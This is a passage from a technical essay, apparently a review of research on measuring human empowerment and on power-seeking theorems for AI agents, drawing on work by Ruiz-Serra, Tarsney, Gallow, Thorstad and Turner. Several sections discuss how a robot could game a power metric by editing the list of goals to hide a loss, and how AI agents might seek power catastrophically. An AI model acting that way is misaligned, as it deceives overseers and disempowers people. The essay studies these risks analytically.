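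Discounting such a goal requires knowing when the person attains it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the first step at which success is guaranteed whatever happens next. This is the moment of arrival for "reach the kitchen" and the end of the period under study for "never enter the room". Over ten steps with γ = 0.9, a person who is certain to stay out of the room has a capability of 0.35, while a person who reaches the kitchen on the first step has 0.9. Discounting therefore favours goals of reaching something over goals of avoiding something. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow γ = 1, which removes this difference, and use it in all their examples.

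They also drop coverage. They assume no goal is guaranteed at the start, so that a person gets no credit before acting. If every goal is out of reach, the sum is zero and power is minus infinity.

### From attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a third quantity, which they call goal revelation, to connect individual power with empowerment, the most information a person's actions could carry into the future. An observer starts out considering N goals equally likely, then watches what happens. Goal revelation is the average number of bits the observer learns about which goal the person is pursuing. It can't exceed log₂ N.

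They prove that, when no trajectory satisfies two goals at once,

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information the person's actions carry ≤ empowerment.

If people usually attain their goals, an observer who guesses whichever goal the trajectory satisfied will usually be right, so the trajectory must carry information about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates error rates to information, gives the floor on revelation. With two goals, capabilities of 0.9 and ζ = 1, the guess is wrong at most 10% of the time, and revelation is at least 0.531 bits. The floor rises with individual power and reaches log₂ N when the person can attain every goal for certain.

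The other two inequalities are simpler. A goal can affect the world only through what the person does, so a trajectory can't contain more information about the goal than about the person's actions. Empowerment is the maximum of the information about actions over all possible ways of acting, so it is at least as large as the value for the way the person actually acts.

A high value later in the chain does not imply high values earlier in it. In one of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a person stands in a hub next to four rooms and a board of seven switches. Each of the four goals is to enter one of the rooms, and the person has three steps. The robot can either make the switches work and block the rooms, or open the rooms and freeze the switches.

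With working switches, the person can flip one of seven or wait, which makes eight distinguishable moves on each of three steps, so empowerment is 3 · log₂ 8 = 9 bits. With open rooms, the person can enter any of the four on the first, second or third step, or never enter one, which makes 13 trajectories and 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches and put every goal out of reach. Adding switches or steps can make the gap in empowerment between the two options arbitrarily large.

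Individual power ranks the two settings the other way round, but only because the goal family leaves out the switches. Suppose the modeller adds to the family every pattern the board could show at the end. With working switches, the person can finish with any pattern that has up to three switches on, which is 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 goals. With open rooms, the person can attain the four room goals and one pattern, the board with every switch off.

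| Measure | Switches work, rooms blocked | Rooms open, switches frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation, four room goals | 0 | 2 bits |
| Individual power, four room goals | Minus infinity | 2 bits |
| Individual power, rooms and board patterns | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |

The switches now also score highest on individual power. Calling them worthless is a judgement about what people want, which the modeller makes when writing the list of goals.

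Goal revelation can be high even when a person never attains their goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface with two possible goals. It delivers the person's goal 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both, so its revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the connections, a person who wants the first outcome gets the second 90% of the time and never gets the first. An observer who knows about the swap learns just as much about the person's goal, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the person's capability for each goal falls from 0.9 to zero. The example holds the person's behaviour fixed. Someone who noticed the swap could press the other button and get what they wanted, so a robot with a poor model of how people learn would misjudge their capability.

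### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed those examples to make the measures disagree, so they also ran a simulation on 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state, the person chose among eight actions, each with randomly drawn probabilities of leading to five outcomes. Each outcome was a goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve the given goal. The simulation used no discounting and set ζ to 1.

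The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as the theorem requires. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The researchers then ranked the 50 states in each environment by each measure and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On average, τ was 0.75 between empowerment and revelation, 0.62 between revelation and the floor, and 0.58 between empowerment and the floor. In this setting the floor ranks states exactly as individual power does, so a τ of 0.58 means that empowerment and individual power rank about one in five pairs of states in opposite orders.

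Empowerment and revelation agreed on the best state in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the floor agreed in 41.8%. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would share a best state only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. The disagreements were usually small, and the state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for revelation. Agreement weakened in larger environments, where the correlation between revelation and the floor fell from 0.62 to 0.56 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

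These environments favoured agreement, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out. Every outcome was a goal, so there was nothing like the board of switches, and nobody had swapped any connections. A theorem of Heitzig and Potham also guarantees that, when every outcome is listed in this way and ζ = 1, a perfectly rational person's individual power is at least as large as their empowerment. On the switchboard, with only the four room goals, individual power was minus infinity and empowerment was 9 bits. The simulation never varied the rule for listing goals, so it gives no evidence about how often a different goal family would change the best state.

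### Comparing success with chance

To monitor a deployed system, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose another floor under goal revelation, which also works when goals overlap. Let p be the rate at which people attain the goal they are pursuing, and q the rate at which a goal picked at random from the list comes true. If all the goals are equally likely, revelation is at least

p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

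If people attain their goals 80% of the time and a random goal comes true 20% of the time, the lower bound is 1.2 bits. Both rates can be estimated from records of people using the system, if someone has labelled which goal each person was pursuing and which goals came true.

Listing a home under three names doesn't inflate the result of this comparison. In the state that secures only a home, three of the four goals come true whatever the person wants, so p and q are both 3/4 and the floor is zero. The same state scored 1.58 bits on individual power.

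However, the floor has the same weakness as revelation. An interface that always delivers the wrong one of two goals has p = 0 and q = 1/2, which gives a floor of 1 bit, so anyone using the floor must also check that p is larger than q. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on this number, because a system rewarded for its own measurement has an incentive to corrupt it. They add that a different goal family would give different numbers and that they did not consider goals outside the family.

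### Choosing goals that suit the robot

A robot that maximises individual power has a similar incentive if it can influence the list of goals. Suppose a person can attain two goals, which gives them 1 bit of power, and the robot's plan would block one of them. With both goals on the list, the plan reduces the person's power to 0 bits. If the robot first removes the goal it will block, the person has 0 bits both before and after the plan, so the measure doesn't record the loss. The axiom on unreachable goals makes this hard to notice afterwards, because restoring a goal that is now out of reach doesn't change the score. A robot could also raise the score by adding several versions of a goal that is easy to serve.

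Heitzig and Potham hope to derive goal families from what language models have learned about people's goals in general, which would avoid collecting data about any one person. They warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate goal sets, and call for independent attempts to break the approach. They also suggest weighting the goals by a changing estimate of what the person wants. That would bring back a goal prior and the problem that a robot might influence the wants it is estimating.

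Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a robot maximising capability can game the choice of its goal family. They announced a companion manuscript on this failure and an architectural change that would fix it. As of early December 2026, it did not appear to be public.

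## Which goal space to use, and which rankings survive any choice

A robot that edits the list of goals can hide a loss of power, but some comparisons have the same result on every list. Suppose option A lets an agent bring about every outcome that option B does, and perhaps more. If rewards depend only on outcomes and the agent always follows the best plan, A is at least as good as B under every reward function.

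The proof takes two lines. Write L(A) for the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about after choosing A, and L(B) for the same set after B. If L(A) includes all of L(B), then for any reward function u

max over L(A) of E[u] ≥ max over L(B) of E[u],

because the best distribution in L(B) is also in L(A). The inequality survives averaging over any prior, multiplying each goal by a positive number, and adding a constant to each goal. It holds for every choice of features too, since a reward that depends on features of an outcome still depends only on the outcome.

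Tarsney calls this relation inclusion and adds a stricter version. If A lets the agent improve on B in every direction, then A is strictly better for every goal except indifference to all outcomes. For example, suppose B gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, and A lets the agent raise any one of them to 1/2, leaving the other two at 1/4 each. The agent might even accept some risk of the worst outcome to have A instead of B.

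| Values of the three outcomes | Value of B | Value of A | Largest risk worth running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1/2, 0 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 1/5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 1/9 |

Every goal in the table ranks A first, but the price an agent would pay for A depends on the goal.

Staying alive fits the pattern of inclusion if a living agent could get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information fits it too, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney concedes that both examples involve some idealisation, and that most real choices rule out something the alternative would have left open.

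### When the path counts

The proof fails once rewards can depend on how the agent reached an outcome. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes an agent that can keep its present desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. If it cares only about getting a or b, keeping its desires is at least as good under every goal. If it can also care whether its desires changed, the possible results are a with the old desires, b with the old desires, and a with the new ones. When the values of these three results are drawn independently from one distribution, changing desires is best for a third of goals.

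A small delay can have the same effect. For example, going north kept one more ending within reach but was a detour for two thirds of goals.

Gallow calls a decision "small world" if different acts can lead to the same outcome, and "grand world" if the description of each outcome specifies which act led to it. In a grand world, no act's outcomes can include another's, so we can't rank acts by inclusion. Gallow proves that every act in such a decision is the single best one under infinitely many possible desires. Gallow thinks grand worlds are the right setting for predicting what an artificial agent would do. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to take time off to seize resources, and a model that leaves out how outcomes are reached rules out this preference.

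### Counting options and counting reasonable choices

Inclusion leaves most pairs of options unranked. Economists met this problem when they tried to rank menus by how much freedom of choice they offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, use three axioms:

- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
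- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they rank.

The only ranking that satisfies all three is counting the options, which they call naive. A menu that offers only a train ranks equal to one that offers only a blue car, so the two menus must still rank equal when each gains a red car. Under this ranking, a traveller who can choose between two cars that differ only in colour has as much freedom as one who can choose between a train and a car.

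A patient agent's POWER ranks menus of guaranteed outcomes the same way under every IID prior in which rewards vary. It therefore has the same problem of ranking the bare room above the workshop, because the room's five dust patterns outnumber the workshop's three pieces of furniture.

In *On Preference and Freedom*, Pattanaik and Xu (1998) judge menus by the preferences a reasonable person might have. One way to do this is to count only the options that some reasonable person might choose from the menu. This rule alone still counts the five dust patterns separately, because someone who is indifferent to dust might choose any of them. They count as one option only if the rule also merges options that every reasonable person is indifferent between.

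Such a count can even contradict inclusion. Suppose reasonable people are divided between bread and rice, and the cook adds a dish that all of them prefer to both. The number of options that anyone would choose falls from two to one, although everyone can now eat better and average optimal value rises.

### What ignorance can rank

The argument for treating every reshuffling of a goal as equally likely is that it lets someone who knows nothing about what an agent wants make predictions without guessing at its goals. Tarsney also requires that the prior not exclude any region of possible utilities and that it give probability zero to goals that value all outcomes equally.

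These conditions extend inclusion to cases where L(A) contains a copy of L(B), meaning that reshuffling the outcomes turns L(B) into a part of L(A). An agent with random goals is then at least as likely to choose A as B. This resembles Turner and colleagues' theorem, but it allows any utility function over final outcomes and doesn't require discounted rewards.

The agent need not be more likely to choose A, even if A offers something beyond the copy. In Tarsney's example, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the "up" lottery into the first "down" lottery, so "down" contains a copy of "up" and has an extra option. But the agent goes up whenever it values the first outcome more than the second, which is half the time. The extra option does raise POWER, because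 "down" is better by a third of the difference in value between those two outcomes when the agent prefers the second, and worse by only a sixth when it prefers the first.

Outside the case of copies, ignorance can leave the ranking undetermined. Tarsney proves this with a pair of options that works for three or more outcomes. With four outcomes, the "veto" option lets the agent rule out one and makes the other three equally likely. The "boost" option lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

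| Goals | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Each row describes a symmetric prior if every outcome is equally likely to be the one that differs from the rest. Tarsney's conditions forbid both priors because they exclude most utilities, but permitted priors can be arbitrarily close to them. The agent almost certainly chooses the veto under some permitted priors and the boost under others. No complete ranking can fit all of these priors, and even ranking the two options as equal fails, because the agent would have to be equally likely to choose either.

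With four outcomes, the veto is better exactly when the two middle outcomes are together worth more than the best and worst together. The answer therefore depends on the shape of the distribution, which symmetry does not determine. Under the even IID prior, the two options tie in POWER and in how often each is best. They also tie on a complete measure that Tarsney considers, the average over all sets of outcomes of the highest probability the agent can give each set. A modeller who relied on any of these measures would call the options equally powerful, but someone who knew that most outcomes would please the agent could confidently predict that it would choose the veto.

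### The exception for near-absolute power

Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that has it can produce every possible lottery, by randomising if necessary, so the set of lotteries it can produce includes every other such set. Absolute power therefore ranks at least as high as any alternative for every goal, even without symmetry.

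Nobody is likely to have quite that much power, but the argument weakens gradually as power decreases. If we score outcomes under each goal from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, an agent that can bring about any outcome with probability at least 1 − ε can get an expected score of at least 1 − ε, whatever its goal. No alternative can offer more than 1, so near-absolute power is never worse than an alternative by more than ε.

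How much an agent would risk for near-absolute power depends on what it expects otherwise. With ε = 0.01, an agent that otherwise expects 0.5 would accept a 49% chance of its worst outcome, while one that otherwise expects 0.95 would accept only about 4%.

Tarsney concludes that convergence on power applies more to agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than to agents in a world like the present one. Today even the most powerful people can't get close to that much power, and seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet private life. The exception also depends on the list of outcomes, because absolute power is arguably impossible if the list distinguishes every detail of the future.

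An agent might also dislike seeking power for its own sake, so no one can be certain that it will choose the more powerful option. But Tarsney suggests that someone who does not know an agent's goals should consider this dislike no more likely than an attraction to power. If so, a tendency toward power could remain.

### Random desires about whole worlds

Gallow also starts from ignorance about the agent's desires, but applies it to grand worlds. Gallow assumes that every world has the same expected satisfaction for the agent, that the distribution in each world is symmetric around this average, and that learning how well one world satisfies the agent reveals nothing about any other. In a one-off decision between two acts, each act is then equally likely to be better, whatever the acts do, even if one leads to the agent's death and the other makes it rich.

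With three or more acts, chance makes a difference. A gamble averages the values of several worlds, so it is less likely than a sure thing to be either very good or very bad. If desires come from a normal distribution, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + …),

where the p's are the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to. This is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for a fair coin toss. With two certain acts and one coin toss, the coin toss is best for about 30% of desires and each certain act for about 35%. Gallow proves that no act's share can fall below 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ when there are n acts, which is 25% for three.

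This tendency to leave less to chance doesn't clearly favour gaining power. Gallow points out that better technology or a smarter mind may make the future harder for the agent to predict, which would be a reason against seeking them.

Gallow finds two other tendencies, both in decisions with several steps. The example of changing desires illustrates one of them, since two thirds of goals lead the agent to keep its desires if all three values come from the same distribution. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the usual reading of such cases and argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

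The other tendency is toward acts that allow more choices later. If an agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for one of four later prizes, waiting is best for four fifths of goals. But an act that allows more choices can also be dangerous. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can end the game safely or play Russian roulette, and if it survives a round it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with playing, so an agent that picks one plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play.

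The result about pairs does not settle the claim it is meant to test. If 99 of 100 plans begin by improving the agent's technology, the best plan will probably begin that way, even though each plan in any pair is equally likely to be the better one. Gallow replied to a similar objection that there are more plans of this kind but each leaves more to chance, and that it is unclear which of these opposing tendencies is stronger.

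The independence condition is also doubtful, because an agent that values one world highly will probably value a nearly identical world too. When critics objected to how the desires are distributed, Gallow asked which distribution they would use instead.

### Simple goals

One option is a simplicity prior, which halves a goal's weight for every extra bit needed to write the goal down. The best argument for it is that people write short objectives, and nobody could write out an arbitrary list of values for every possible history. Turner has argued in discussion that simple goals may favour power even when a uniform choice among all goals over histories would not. A simple reward usually includes a way to earn points repeatedly in many situations, so the agent does better by avoiding shutdown and keeping control.

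But the length of a goal depends on the language used to describe it. Suppose each goal is to produce one particular result, and that naming a piece of furniture takes 3 bits while naming a dust pattern takes 10. The three furniture goals then have a total weight of 3/8 and the five dust goals 5/1,024, so nearly 99% of the prior weight is on goals that favour the workshop. In a language that swaps these lengths, more than 99% is on goals that favour the bare room.

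Description lengths in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one can include a translator for the other. The resulting weights can still differ enormously, since a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. English would favour the workshop, which is perhaps a good reason to use something like English for goals that people will write.

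A simplicity prior also breaks the symmetry that the theorems rely on. "Be switched off" is a short goal, so the prior might well give it more than the 1/7 probability that put the dead end above the right room. A simplicity prior also doesn't remove every goal about the agent's own actions, since "always press 0" is short too. Turner similarly replied to Ofer that many simple goals refer to the action log.

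### Goals that fit an agent's training

Krakovna and Kramar's set of training-compatible goals is a strong choice for predicting a particular agent, because it excludes goals that the agent's behaviour has already ruled out. Choosing a goal space on grounds of ignorance or simplicity leaves out this evidence from training. The weak point of the training-compatible set is the assumption that training is equally likely to produce each remaining goal.

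Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects to this kind of equal treatment, which he calls designer neutrality. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. In three quarters of the permutations of these values, one of the crimes ranks highest. But the person's upbringing was not equally likely to produce each permutation, so this share doesn't show that they were lucky to turn out decent. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the share of permutations in which a crime ranks highest without making the person any more dangerous.

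The example doesn't show how reliably training produces the intended goals. In the June 2026 paper, Thorstad points out that language models can explain why it would be wrong to infect people with tumours to speed up cancer research. Such answers are evidence that a model understands what people value, but weaker evidence about what it will pursue. Thorstad's 2024 paper also draws this distinction.

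Another of Thorstad's objections concerns the list of states. The dead end in the small world could be replaced with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states, each one step from all the others, a patient agent has POWER 10/11 there under the even IID prior, against 2/3 in the right room. If the theorems predict that agents will go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If instead a sophisticated agent would see that the ten states are much alike and value them similarly, we can infer little from the number of states, which the original argument about shutdown relied on.

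The second answer is more plausible, and it means merging the ten states as one would merge the dust patterns. Counting can still work after that, but someone has to find out which differences the agent's goals depend on.

Turner's later view supports the same conclusion. When a critic argued that the optimal policy in anything like the real world would need infinite computing power, Turner at first defended optimal policies as a useful simplification, but later called this a serious error that had made the work much less useful. In Turner's revised view, the theorems give interesting results about an agent's internal utility function, which the agent applies to the concepts it plans with, but they don't describe optimal policies for the reward function that a designer wrote.

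This changes what the list of outcomes should contain. If an agent plans in terms of chairs, tables and shelves, and has no concept for a particular dust pattern, the merged list is the right one and the workshop has more POWER. Defining the reward function over pixels would not change that unless training also gave the agent different concepts. In this version, the choice of goal space depends partly on facts about the agent.

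The theorems don't cover how training selects among internal goals. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Thorstad replies that this claim goes well beyond what they proved and needs its own argument.

### From useful goals to pursued ones

Even with the right goal space, a high ranking for power doesn't determine what an agent will do. Thorstad separates three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of final goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably seek those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would seek them to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

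POWER bears mainly on Goal Realization, since it measures a position's value once the agent is there. It leaves out the time and the risk of failure that, in Gallow's example, keep most people from trying to become billionaires. Optimality probability comes closer to Goal Pursuit because it accounts for these drawbacks, provided the reward function includes them. Neither quantity measures how far an agent would go to reach the position.

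Benson-Tilsen and Soares address this last question more directly in an older model, which Thorstad examines in detail. The model divides the universe into regions and adds up the agent's utility from each. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it will remove the resources there whenever they are worth more elsewhere than what it takes to extract them. If the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most c, the agent will still remove them when the gain elsewhere exceeds c. Thorstad answers that designers could give the region where people live a large weight, and resources would then flow into it. In this model, the danger to people depends on the scale of one goal relative to the others, and the theorems take that scale as given.

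An agent can also gain power without taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all of whom would give in to any suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

These objections weaken the claim that catastrophe is the default, but they don't make it safe to ignore the tendency to seek power. Tarsney notes that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

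### Goals that people hold or might come to hold

The natural goals to use in a measure of human power are the ones people actually hold. The measure then gives no weight to power over outcomes that nobody cares about, such as the patterns on the switchboard. But it also shows no loss of power when the door is locked on a prisoner who has stopped wanting to leave. To count that loss, the measure must include goals the prisoner might come to hold, as in Kreps's model of a diner who doesn't yet know what they will want.

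Someone then has to decide which future goals are plausible enough to include. Pattanaik and Xu use the preferences a reasonable person might have, which excludes goals about dust patterns but gives whoever defines "reasonable" influence over the ranking. Compiling the list from people's own answers reduces that influence, but people can't easily name things they don't yet want.

If one set of outcomes includes another, no choice of outcome-based goals can make the smaller set rank higher for a perfectly rational agent. For example, if locking a door only removes outcomes, it can't increase such a prisoner's power under any list of these goals, though a badly chosen list may show no loss. Real people, however, may do worse with more options. Gallow notes that a longer menu takes more effort to consider, so it can be rational to prefer a shorter one.

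Heitzig and Potham's measure allows for such mistakes, and under it even inclusion can fail to settle the ranking. Suppose a person with two options gets the one they want 95% of the time, but with eight more options they succeed only 60% of the time. Take ζ = 2 and ignore discounting. If only the original two outcomes are on the list of goals, the two-option menu gives log₂(2 × 0.95²), or 0.85 bits, and the ten-option menu gives −0.47. If all ten outcomes are on the list, the two-option menu still gives 0.85 bits, but the ten-option menu gives 1.85. So whether the eight extra options make the person more powerful depends on whether the list treats their outcomes as things someone might want.
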